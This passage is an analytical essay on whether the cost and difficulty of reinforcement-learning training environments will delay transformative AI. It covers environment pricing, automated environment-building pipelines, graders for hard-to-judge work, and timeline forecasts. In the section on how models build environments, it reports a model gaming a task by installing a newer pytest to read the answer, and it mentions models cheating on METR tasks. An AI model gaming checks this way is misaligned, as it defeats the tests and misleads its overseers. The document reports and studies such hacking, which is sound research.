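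Longer tasks raise both estimates. Erdil and colleagues cite Epoch AI's finding that the length of an attempt was growing fivefold each year. Two more years at that rate would raise their figure to $60,000 per task if the price per token stayed the same. A reader of Greenblatt's essay on the Redwood Research blog worried that environments for month-long work would cost an astronomical amount. If token prices don't fall quickly, the reader may be right about the cost of computation, even if the environment itself stays cheap.

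Total spending is harder to establish. The news outlet The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computation for research and development in 2026.

Newer figures show fast growth, but they mostly cover all kinds of training data, not just environments. *The AI “data factory” behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi, relays financial details of Mercor, which hires experts to produce and assess training data. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from AI model developers, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data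 Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, with no separate figure for environments.

Environments seem to account for a growing share of AI training work. A manager at the data company Scale AI told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, profiles Halluminate, which sells environments for financial work. According to its chief executive, Jerry Wu, its customers include four of the five leading American developers of closed models, and annual revenue is running in the "mid-eight figures". If that means about $50 million, revenue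 is more than $5 million for each of the nine employees.

Halluminate's work also gives an idea of how complicated an office task can be and still have a grader. In August 2026 it published a test of 88 tasks based on anonymised company acquisitions. One task asks the model to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and notes from four meetings. The terms change along the way, and the model has to find the latest instructions and follow them without changing the rest of the contract. The best of seven leading models averaged 51%. Models often relied on instructions that a later message had replaced.

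Wu estimates that his environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for training, which is an eightfold to sixteenfold increase over two years. If prices rose in proportion, a task that costs $1,000 today would then cost $8,000 to $16,000. Wu benefits if customers believe they will need new environments, but Barber and Denain's interviewees also described discarding tasks once models had mastered them.

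The interviewees thought quality control limited growth more than money did. They said experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage. A contractor may let a language model write the tasks, or claim to have checked a grader without doing so. One founder said the company's only obstacle to earning more was producing more tasks at the required quality.

### The cost of covering every job

O*NET, a US government database of occupations, lists about 19,000 job tasks. Suppose a developer wanted 1,000 graded instances of each task, such as 1,000 different sets of accounts to reconcile, and paid $1,000 per instance. The table shows the cost in this case and with fewer or more instances, and adds the cost of computation at Mechanize's rate of $2,400.

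| Instances of each job task | Total instances | Cost of building them | Cost of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 million | $1.9 billion | $4.6 billion |
| 1,000 | 19 million | $19 billion | $46 billion |
| 10,000 | 190 million | $190 billion | $456 billion |

Building the 19 million instances in the middle row would cost about as much as OpenAI's projected spending on research computation for 2026. A large company could spread that cost over several years. In a similar but smaller calculation, Greenblatt thought AI companies might reasonably spend a twentieth of their budgets on environments, which could easily come to $1 billion. At $1,000 each, that would buy a million environments, or about 53 for every job task in O*NET.

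The bill could be smaller, because many job tasks overlap and a builder who has made one instance can often produce variants cheaply. Labour is a bigger problem than money. $1,000 buys half a week of work from an expert paid $100,000 for a 50-week year. If every instance took that long, 19 million would take 190,000 years of work, or 19,000 people working for ten years. The industry already struggles to check its contractors' work and would have great trouble managing that many people.

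The calculation also assumes that $1,000 buys a usable instance of any job task. O*NET lists tasks in short sentences for chief executives as well as bookkeepers. An expert can turn "reconcile the accounts" into an instruction and a grader in a few days. Nobody knows how to do this for choosing a company's strategy or for research judgement, so neither has a price yet. Much physical work needs real equipment or a simulator, which would cost far more. O*NET also describes occupations in general, so it leaves out the local knowledge that Patel's biologist used to recognise macrophages on her own laboratory's slides.

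For work that people know how to specify, the cost of environments could plausibly delay AI by several years. It would delay AI by several decades only if nearly every skill needed tens of thousands of expensive instances.

### Whether better environments would speed up progress

Greenblatt dismissed the sudden jump that others expected. They argued that AI companies had used a lot of computation on poor environments because they couldn't find enough good ones quickly, and that the same computation would achieve much more once good ones arrived.

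He replied that better environments had probably already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. A steady trend in AI is the sum of many advances, each of which looks like a break with the past to the people working on it. Companies keep shifting effort to whatever seems most promising, and what they move to environments comes from other work that was nearly as useful. He counted perhaps two advances in about 20 years, or about one a decade, that clearly broke the trend: training neural networks at large scale, and possibly scaling up pre-training.

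Greenblatt considered several objections. One was that companies had neglected environments until recently, so catching up would bring unusually large gains. He called this possible but saw little public evidence for it. Another was that companies were making serious mistakes in their training runs and were about to stop. He thought they would always make such mistakes, because each run is larger than the last, and that even a fourfold gain in effective computation amounts to only about half a year of progress. A third objection was based on rumours that OpenAI had found a much better way of grading, which had helped it reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He guessed that this would bring forward progress in programming by less than three months.

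The most important objection to predicting a long delay is that AI might soon build good environments for itself. Greenblatt expected AI to help more and more, rather than suddenly take over the work. He guessed that engineers need a few days to make a new class of high-quality environments, so a model could mostly do the job alone once it completed 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time. He expected that around 2028. A reader replied that substantial gains from automation before then seemed to conflict with his overall thesis and could lead to self-improvement. Greenblatt had already accepted that a self-improvement loop might speed up progress, but he expected it to build up gradually.

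His argument is strongest if companies can move effort freely to the best opportunity. If they lack people who can build environments, or can test only a few ideas at a time, a good opportunity might go unused for years and produce a jump when somebody takes it. The trend he extends is also only a few years old.

Environments still matter. Greenblatt points out that progress would have slowed without a stream of such advances, so AI companies may have to keep improving their environments just to stay on the trend.

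### How AI models build environments

Automation would relieve the shortage of people, and developers already use it widely. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes one method in detail. An invented example, such as the work of an accounts clerk, makes the method's steps easier to follow.

1. A planning model decides what the clerk's computer should contain, such as invoices, emails, a database of suppliers and a working imitation of an accounting program. It searches the web to make the details realistic.
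2. Other models write the files and fill the database. A reviewing model checks that names, dates and sums agree everywhere, and any errors go back for repair.
3. A model explores the finished setting and writes a task to suit it, such as finding every invoice the firm has paid twice and asking the suppliers for refunds.
4. The grader is a list of yes-or-no checks. Code checks the refund total, and a language model checks whether each letter explains the mistake.
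5. Several models, some stronger than others, attempt the task. A reviewing model reads the attempts and their scores. It loosens checks that reject good work and tightens checks that accept unfinished work.
6. Models write false solutions that look right, to see whether the grader accepts them. Further checks catch a model that changes records it had no reason to touch.

Everything runs locally and returns to the same starting state after each attempt. The method has produced thousands of environments.

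Programming tasks go through similar checks. A coding model attempts each task four times, and an auditing model separately assesses whether each attempt is correct. The tests may be too lax if they pass an attempt that the auditor rates as wrong, or too strict if they fail one that it rates as correct. Where a correct repair exists, the developers run the tests eight times before and after applying it, and reject tests that give inconsistent results.

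Developers have to keep searching environments for loopholes. Early in training, one MiMo model had to repair an old version of the testing program pytest. It installed a newer version and read the answer there. The developers cut off network access, deleted later versions of the code and set a separate "hack agent" to look for other shortcuts. It found many that they had not seen, and they kept fixing these and rerunning the agent until it could find no working shortcut in any environment. They still check the model's attempts during training, because as it improves it may find shortcuts that the hack agent missed.

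A task must also be possible. *AutoGym* (2026) observes that systems that generate environments typically write a task before knowing whether it has a solution that a grader could check. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) has a model write the instruction, files, reference solution and tests together, and a task enters training only if the reference solution gets full marks. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes a model that writes tasks for copies of websites, each with a short program. The program completes the task inside the copy, which shows that the task is possible, and returns the facts the grader will look for, such as the name of the right apartment building.

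These checks reject many candidates. According to SemiAnalysis, SWE-rebench, an automated collection of programming tasks, started from 450,000 changes that programmers had made to public software. Filters and tests left 21,336 usable tasks, or about one in 21. A low yield needn't make the tasks expensive. If each candidate cost $10 to generate and check, each usable task would cost about $210, close to the bottom of the range that people charge.

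SWE-smith, another method in the SemiAnalysis article, gets more tasks from the same software by breaking working programs. A language model introduces a subtle error, or a simple program removes a loop or swaps two branches of the code. The method can also undo an old bug fix, or combine several small errors into a harder task. It keeps a candidate task only if the change makes at least one existing test fail. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar combination of programmers' past changes and artificial bugs.

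Breaking a program is usually much easier than finding out what is wrong with it, so a model can set problems that it can't yet solve reliably. That matters because, according to *AutoGym*, similar models can generally solve the tasks that a model writes in a single pass, so they would learn little from them.

Xiaomi's pipeline still uses bulk generation, which Erdil and colleagues had predicted developers would give up. It better fits Greenblatt's expectation of gradual help from AI. Models do most of the writing and checking, but Xiaomi's employees contributed real programming requests, and the company also used tasks from public collections and commercial suppliers. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports a similar mixture at Mercor, which spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries but still depends on human experts.

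### Practice that adapts to the model

Generated tasks also need the right difficulty, which changes as the model learns. A program can adjust it automatically. Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use this rule:

new difficulty = old difficulty + β × (success rate − target)

In their example, β is 2 and the target success rate is 0.5. If a model succeeds in six of eight attempts, its success rate is 0.75 and the difficulty rises by half a level. If it succeeds in two, the difficulty falls by half a level. Most groups of attempts therefore still contain both successes and failures.

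A developer could go further and let a model set its own exercises. One copy might write a short program, and another would predict what it prints. Running the program would give the right answer. If the first copy earned a higher score for programs that the second predicted correctly about half the time, it would learn to write exercises of suitable difficulty. Nobody would have to supply a task or an answer. But this works only where answers can be checked without relying on the model's own judgment, as in AlphaZero's games.

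### Generated worlds

World models could make the setting itself cheaper to build. A world model is a neural network that predicts what happens next when somebody acts. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in 2025, turns a text description into a scene that a user can move around in. For robot training, this could replace much of the work of modelling and arranging objects by hand.

Companies are investing heavily in this idea. In October 2026, Inc. Russia reported that Reactor, a start-up that sells software for running world models, had raised a total of $74 million, partly from Nvidia's investment arm. The same week, the chip company AMD announced plans to buy the world-model developer World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares, and the video company Runway released the first version of its own world model for anyone to download. Reactor says it can run world models that respond to a robot's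 actions, so developers can test the robot's software in generated scenes. Testing is less demanding than training, because a test has to reveal faults, while a training environment also has to stay accurate when the model being trained tries actions that could exploit its errors.

That is a serious difficulty, because world models learn mostly from video and can make mistakes that look convincing. If a generated cup sticks slightly too well to a robot's fingers, a robot in training may learn a grip that drops real cups. A conventional simulator has errors too, but its developers can find and change the rule that causes one, whereas a neural network has no such rule to edit.

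A generated scene also comes without a grader. For a robot that stacks boxes, a second model can check the final image to see whether the boxes are standing. For an AI manager, the world model would have to predict how twelve employees respond to a reorganisation over a year, and video, like company records, seldom shows how people would have responded to a different decision. Language models can already predict what a command line will print, and those predictions are much easier to check because developers can run the real command and compare the output.

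### Tasks without a clear right answer

Whether automation can help with the tasks that worried greghb and Ngo depends on the grader. Web design is a useful test because it has no single right answer, though experienced designers agree about many failures. Choubey and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights to improve the look of web pages, using environments mostly generated by programs.

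A coding model first wrote complete pages, a slow step done once per page. Programs then damaged good pages in 14 ways, for example by making the spacing uneven or the text too faint. Each kind of damage breaks one design principle, and a matching measurement detects it. The model being trained receives a description of the symptom, such as a page that feels cramped, and has up to 20 turns to edit the code, rebuild the page and read a written report of its layout, but it never sees the grader. In other environments, the model designs a page from scratch, and grading relies more on model judges and comparisons between attempts.

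The researchers let a measurement or a judge's criterion count towards the score only if it passed four tests.

| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Matches experts' preferences in at least 85% of comparisons |
| Sensitivity | Falls when a program damages the page and recovers after repair, in at least 90% of cases |
| Resistance to tricks | Prefers a page built to fool it over a better one in at most 20% of cases |
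| Stability | Gives the same verdict at least 90% of the time |

Only 7 of 16 measurements and 6 of 10 types of criteria passed. Developers who skip such tests may therefore be training on many scores that experts would not accept.

This training raised the model's score on the researchers' own test from 0.630 to 0.795 on familiar kinds of task, and from 0.598 to 0.700 on kinds it had not been trained on. Designers who didn't know which model had made each page preferred the trained model's page to the original model's in 60% of comparisons. This is a real but moderate improvement, since 50% would mean no difference. Much of the advantage depended on letting the model inspect and revise its work. The trained model's pages for different clients were slightly more alike than the original model's, which is a drawback in work that should be distinctive.

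Experts were still needed, but not to grade every attempt. The researchers calculate that 385 comparisons are enough to estimate a criterion's agreement with experts to within five percentage points. A small panel could make the 3,850 comparisons needed for ten criteria, and the automatic grader could then score any number of attempts. During training, the researchers also compare the automatic scores with those of experts or of a judge not used in training. If the automatic scores rise while the others stay flat, they suspend the environment until a person has reviewed it.

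*MiMo-V2.6* describes a similar approach to visual design, on a much larger scale. A grader first checks whether each attempt works, follows the instructions and meets a basic standard of appearance. A model then compares all the attempts at the same request and rewards the better ones. Comparison helps because two good designs may have little in common, so a fixed list of criteria would reward only one of them.

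The same methods should suit much of the professional work that people find easier to judge than to define. A program could remove an argument from a good legal memo, or put an outdated figure into a financial report, and have a model repair the document. Experts would check a sample of the grades. Someone still has to know what good work looks like, so the human-quality ceiling that Forethought describes applies to the grader even when AI writes all the tasks.

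Research judgement is harder to produce this way. A program could introduce a flaw into a sound research plan, such as by removing a control experiment, and a model could learn to find it. This would teach the model to avoid mistakes that scientists already recognise. But damaging a successful five-year project cannot show which other project would have been better.

Choubey and colleagues mention one attempt at the harder problem, called Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. It trains one model to judge which research ideas will have more impact, then rewards a second model for proposing ideas that win the judge's comparisons. The second model can practise against the judge's score as often as the developer likes. But the score only predicts an idea's impact, and without new results the developer couldn't tell whether the judge was choosing well.

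## Which tasks must be learned, and how far the answer moves timelines

Covering every job task in O*NET would take billions of dollars and a huge amount of expert work, but transformative AI may not need to master every job. Kokotajlo thought one transformative task with obtainable data would be enough, while greghb and Karnofsky doubted there were many independent ones to choose from. Karnofsky suggested science and engineering.

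### The tasks that science requires

Karnofsky uses the name PASTA for AI systems that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. In his examples, these systems would have to learn science from teachers, textbooks and homework as effectively as a person does, and advance it by asking questions, doing analyses and writing papers.

Developers already have graders for much of the work involved in learning and doing science. Homework problems have answers, and a program can often check an analysis by rerunning it. Nobody has demonstrated a grader for choosing which question to research. Limiting the list of tasks AI must learn to those in science therefore removes thousands of occupations but leaves research judgement on the list.

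Another commenter in greghb's discussion suggested a way to identify what AI must learn. Researchers would list the tasks a typical person can do and find the smallest set of experiences that makes each one possible. They would then ask why AI can't yet learn each task. The experience might be missing from its training, the architecture might not be able to use it, or the model might be too small. For research judgement, the experience might be several years as a doctoral student, including failed projects and a supervisor's remarks about them. Most of that leaves no written record, so developers might find out which experience is missing but still not know how to get it.

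Kokotajlo wanted a more detailed version of Bio Anchors to include several transformative tasks and their effects on one another. He thought that everything else might come soon after AI sped up research and development. That would make AI research the most important task to learn. But automating it would not by itself transform the economy, because the better AI software it produced would still have to learn other work.

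*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this last step would not follow quickly. It assumes that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise them. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help, because in most cases the data doesn't exist. Simulations wouldn't help either, partly because automated researchers couldn't judge success at tasks they don't yet understand.

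Forethought expects much of that data to come from recordings of people at work. This is least convincing for work such as running a company. But the essay is about superintelligence across all domains, which transformative AI doesn't require. AI could transform the economy while remaining poor at running companies if it learned enough of the jobs that people can record.

### How much AI research AI can do

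In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

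Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4. None was at AL5, where AI would have to identify a problem and decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy the solution.

This is fast progress, but Anthropic rated itself, using its own models and drawing on Slack messages and other internal records. The index also measures how independently Claude works, not how much each task matters. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without making any of the decisions that set the direction of research.

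An outside check followed in November. METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data from Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, the researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use. Employees said AI was helping mainly as an assistant and had so far made few fully autonomous contributions.

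Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

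AI can double the pace of research without any research judgement. Suppose a project takes ten months, six for engineering and four for deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI made the engineering instant, the project would take four months, which is 2.5 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would also have to cut the four months of judgement to one. So training AI in an environment for engineering could speed up research substantially, but a much larger speedup would require AI to shorten the judgement too.

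People's attention already seems to limit the pace. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The growth in supervision is the stronger evidence, because an idle agent costs little and the 80% may partly mean that employees start more agents than they can supervise.

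A laboratory can partly make up for poor judgement by running more experiments. If a good researcher's ideas work one time in five and an AI's work one time in twenty, the AI needs four times as many experiments to get the same number of successes. An AI company can afford that for small tests on its own computers, but not for training runs that take months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

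The most encouraging result on research judgement comes from a June 2026 Anthropic paper, as summarised by the news site gentic.news. The paper compared how models and researchers chose the next step in a research session. The best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This suggests that some research judgement improves as models improve, whether or not anyone has built an environment for it. But a next step is a small decision, and its results may appear within hours. According to the summary, people were still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends.

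Progress has been much clearer on research tasks that a program can grade. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which an AI system gets the code and data from a published paper and must rerun everything to confirm that the results match. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

Other evidence from real research is less favourable. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam (September 2026) reads OpenAI's results as showing that its models stayed near 15 minutes on real research tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the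 questions had a similar outcome.

Two cases are a very small sample, and researchers may judge rival attempts at their own question harshly. Still, the agents' failures fit the environment argument. They could write and run the code, which developers know how to grade, but could not turn it into research that experts accepted. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish makes a similar distinction in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He understood METR to have concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

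For Kokotajlo's argument, then, AI research is a partly obtainable task. Developers have enough data and graders to automate much of the engineering, and that automation is already speeding up their work. Whether they can automate the rest depends on the judgement that greghb and Ngo were worried about.

### How much weight to give a bottleneck

Cotra gave 10% of her total weight to the possibility that no amount of computing power would be enough with the ideas of 2020. Kokotajlo paraphrased this as saying that not even 10⁷⁰ operations would be enough. He asked how that much computation could fall short, since it is 10²⁹ times her estimate for the whole of evolution, which did produce intelligence. One explanation is that intelligence needs an architecture that a brute-force search wouldn't find. The other is an extreme shortage of data or environments, in which case more computing power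 would only give an AI more practice at the wrong things.

Kokotajlo thought the line between these explanations was blurry, and his 5% for the shortage is only a rough reading of Cotra's 10%. Cotra told Filan that choosing weights was the most subjective part of her work, and neither she nor Kokotajlo derived the 5% from a study of environments.

A simple calculation shows how much the weight matters. Take the Bio Anchors probabilities that Karnofsky reports, about 10% by 2036, 50% by 2055 and 80% by 2100, as the chances of transformative AI if there is no environment bottleneck. Let w be the chance of a bottleneck so severe that it rules out transformative AI before 2100. The overall chance by any given year is then:

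(1 − w) × the chance by that year without a bottleneck

The median is the year when the overall probability reaches 50%. If w is the chance of a bottleneck, the probability without one has to reach 50% ÷ (1 − w). The Bio Anchors probability rises by 30 percentage points between 2055 and 2100, which is two-thirds of a point per year if it rises in a straight line. If w is 5%, the probability without a bottleneck has to reach 52.6%. The extra 2.6 points take about four years, so the median moves from 2055 to about 2059. If w is 25%, the probability has to reach 66.7%. The extra 16.7 points take 25 years, so the median moves to about 2080.

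An invented forecast that gives a 50% chance by 2032 and 80% by 2040 rises by 3.75 points per year. Gaining the same 16.7 points then takes only about four and a half years, so the median moves to about 2036.

| Chance of a bottleneck | Median, Bio Anchors | Median, steeper forecast | Chance by 2100 (Bio Anchors) or 2040 (steeper forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2055 | 2032 | 80% |
| 5% | 2059 | 2033 | 76% |
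| 25% | 2080 | 2036 | 60% |
| 35% | 2095 | 2039 | 52% |

The bottleneck removes the same share of the probability from both forecasts. It delays the median more under Bio Anchors because that forecast spreads its probability over many decades, so the loss takes longer to make up. If w exceeds 37.5%, the median is later than 2100 under Bio Anchors and later than 2040 under the steeper forecast.

The steeper forecast is closer to current opinion. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the discussion in 2026 ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and by 2022 Cotra had moved her own date to 2040. Someone with a forecast like this could take the environment problem seriously and still move their median by only a few years.

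The chance of a late arrival can change a lot even when the median moves little. Adding a 25% chance of a bottleneck to the steeper forecast raises its probability of no transformative AI by 2040 from 20% to 40%. Someone planning a career or a pension may care more about that increase than about the four-year shift in the median.

The calculation also assumes that a bottleneck lasts until at least 2100. If there is instead a 25% chance of a 20-year delay, the Bio Anchors median moves to about 2065 rather than 2080. The median on the steeper forecast is about 2036 in both cases, because a 20-year delay would lower the chance of transformative AI by 2036 to what the forecast gave for 2016, which is zero. To find the median, a forecaster who expects transformative AI soon therefore needs to estimate how likely a long bottleneck is, but not whether it would last 20 years or 80.

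The first example double-counts slightly, because the Bio Anchors probabilities already include Cotra's 10%. If half of that 10% covers environments, as Kokotajlo thought, raising the weight to 25% adds only 20 percentage points, and the median moves to about 2075.

Using the same weight for every year is also too simple. According to Karnofsky, Cotra says in her report that its forecast is probably too aggressive about the next few years and too conservative about the period more than 50 years away. Environments could be one reason, since developers have much less time to build them before 2036 than before 2100. If the chance that environments are not ready were 25% in 2036 but only 5% in 2100, the Bio Anchors probabilities would fall to 7.5% for 2036 and 76% for 2100.

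The weight should also change as evidence comes in. On the steeper forecast, someone who starts with a 25% chance of a bottleneck has a 40% chance of reaching 2040 without transformative AI, and 25 of those 40 points come from the bottleneck. If that happens, they should raise their probability of a bottleneck to 62.5% (25 ÷ 40). Results on research judgement and other tasks that are hard to grade will provide evidence much sooner.

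For some decisions, the probability assigned to a bottleneck hardly matters. Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to know whether transformative AI was plausible within 10 to 20 years, and it had been working with a probability of at least 10% by 2036. A 25% chance of a bottleneck lowers the Bio Anchors probability for 2036 from 10% to 7.5%, and the steeper forecast's from 65% to 49%. The choice of forecast changes the probability far more than the bottleneck does.

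### What the trends already include

Many of the steeper forecasts rely on METR's time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In the January data, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter 80% horizon.

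METR's tasks can no longer measure the best models well. Anthropic reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored cheating. Nobody can reliably tell from these figures whether the trend has sped up or slowed during 2026.

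A more basic limit is that METR's trend covers only tasks METR can score, which are the kind of work that developers can also build environments for. The trend might continue as before even if models stopped improving at research judgement altogether.

METR's study of Anthropic has the same weakness. Its main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) quotes METR's estimate that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also saw no sign that a lack of data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. Infobae reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate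 the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more research tasks could make progress faster than estimated.

This is still evidence against a severe shortage in the near future. If Anthropic were running out of useful environments for well-defined tasks, its scores would probably be rising more slowly, not faster. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt's prediction of a steady pace looks too cautious if METR is right.

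METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. Mowshowitz quotes a stronger view from Cotra, who now works at METR, that Anthropic seems to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That acceleration is in a field where training environments are comparatively easy to build.

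### What current forecasts assume

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, AI Futures, shortened its timelines, partly because of METR's newer time-horizon data. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this milestone as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

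The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), set a demanding standard for AGI, requiring it to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asks separate questions about a "weakly general" AI and the first general AI system. The Metaculus dates come from its question list of 26 July 2026.

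| Milestone | Forecaster | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus | October 2032 |
| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Institute's superforecasters | 2047 |
| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Institute's experts | 2050 |

Much of the spread in timelines comes from differences between the milestones being forecast. An automated coder mainly needs skills that developers can grade. The institute's definition covers every office occupation, so a single occupation that nobody can build a training environment for could delay that milestone. A forecast date for an automated coder is therefore poor evidence about when AI will meet the institute's definition.

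The institute's dates also assume that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it exists before 2100. Multiplying that by the 50% conditional chance of AGI by 2050 gives an overall chance of roughly 40% by that year. The overall median would be the year when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50 ÷ 80), which is later than 2050. The arithmetic is the same as for a 20% chance of a bottleneck, but here the 20% covers every obstacle, including wars and regulation. The institute has since said that benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

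None of these forecasts has a separate published estimate for environments. The panel and Metaculus users may have considered them, but we can't tell how much from a median. Kokotajlo's update relies partly on METR's trend, which already reflects all the environments developers have built. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, extends Anthropic's automation figures to project that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the last parts of the work will be as easy to automate as the first 25%.

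Adding a bottleneck to such a forecast risks counting ordinary difficulties twice, because the trend already includes the slowdown from buggy simulators, faulty graders and discarded tasks. The adjustment should cover only the chance that developers stop finding environments useful enough to sustain the trend before AI has learned the tasks that matter.

*A Bear Case*, a set of predictions written before the release of GPT-5, treats environments as the limit. It predicted that reinforcement learning would make models reliable in certain fixed environments but would not generalise much beyond fields where results are easy to verify. It said model-generated feedback and longer reasoning might help elsewhere, but only by a fixed amount. The rejected research in the study by Kirgis and colleagues fits this prediction. Astra's success at unfamiliar games counts against the stronger claim that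 models reliably fail outside the environments they trained in, though those games were easy to score. Models' improvement at choosing the next research step is harder to reconcile with the prediction, if it continues.

An explicit forecast would need separate growth rates for tasks that developers can grade and for real research. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures team guessed that serious self-improvement would begin at a time horizon of between a few weeks and a few months. One month of full-time work, about 167 hours, falls within that range. If the horizon on METR's tasks started at 16 hours in March 2026 and doubled every four months, it would reach one month in spring 2027.

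Naam's figure of 15 minutes on real research tasks is a much lower starting point, and reaching 167 hours from there takes about 9.4 doublings. The date depends mostly on the growth rate.

| Doubling time on real research tasks | Time needed | Date, starting in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 years | Late 2029 |
| 8 months | 6 years | Late 2032 |
| 24 months | 19 years | Mid-2045 |

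These dates are only illustrative, because the two starting points come from different models and different kinds of task, and a month on METR's tasks might mean something different from a month of real research. In this calculation, if AI starts from a lower level on real research but improves at the same rate as on METR's tasks, it reaches a month's work two or three years later. For a delay of nearly two decades, progress on real research would have to be about six times slower than on METR's tasks. For a longer delay, it would have to be slower still or stop. Naam thinks progress on real research has hardly begun.
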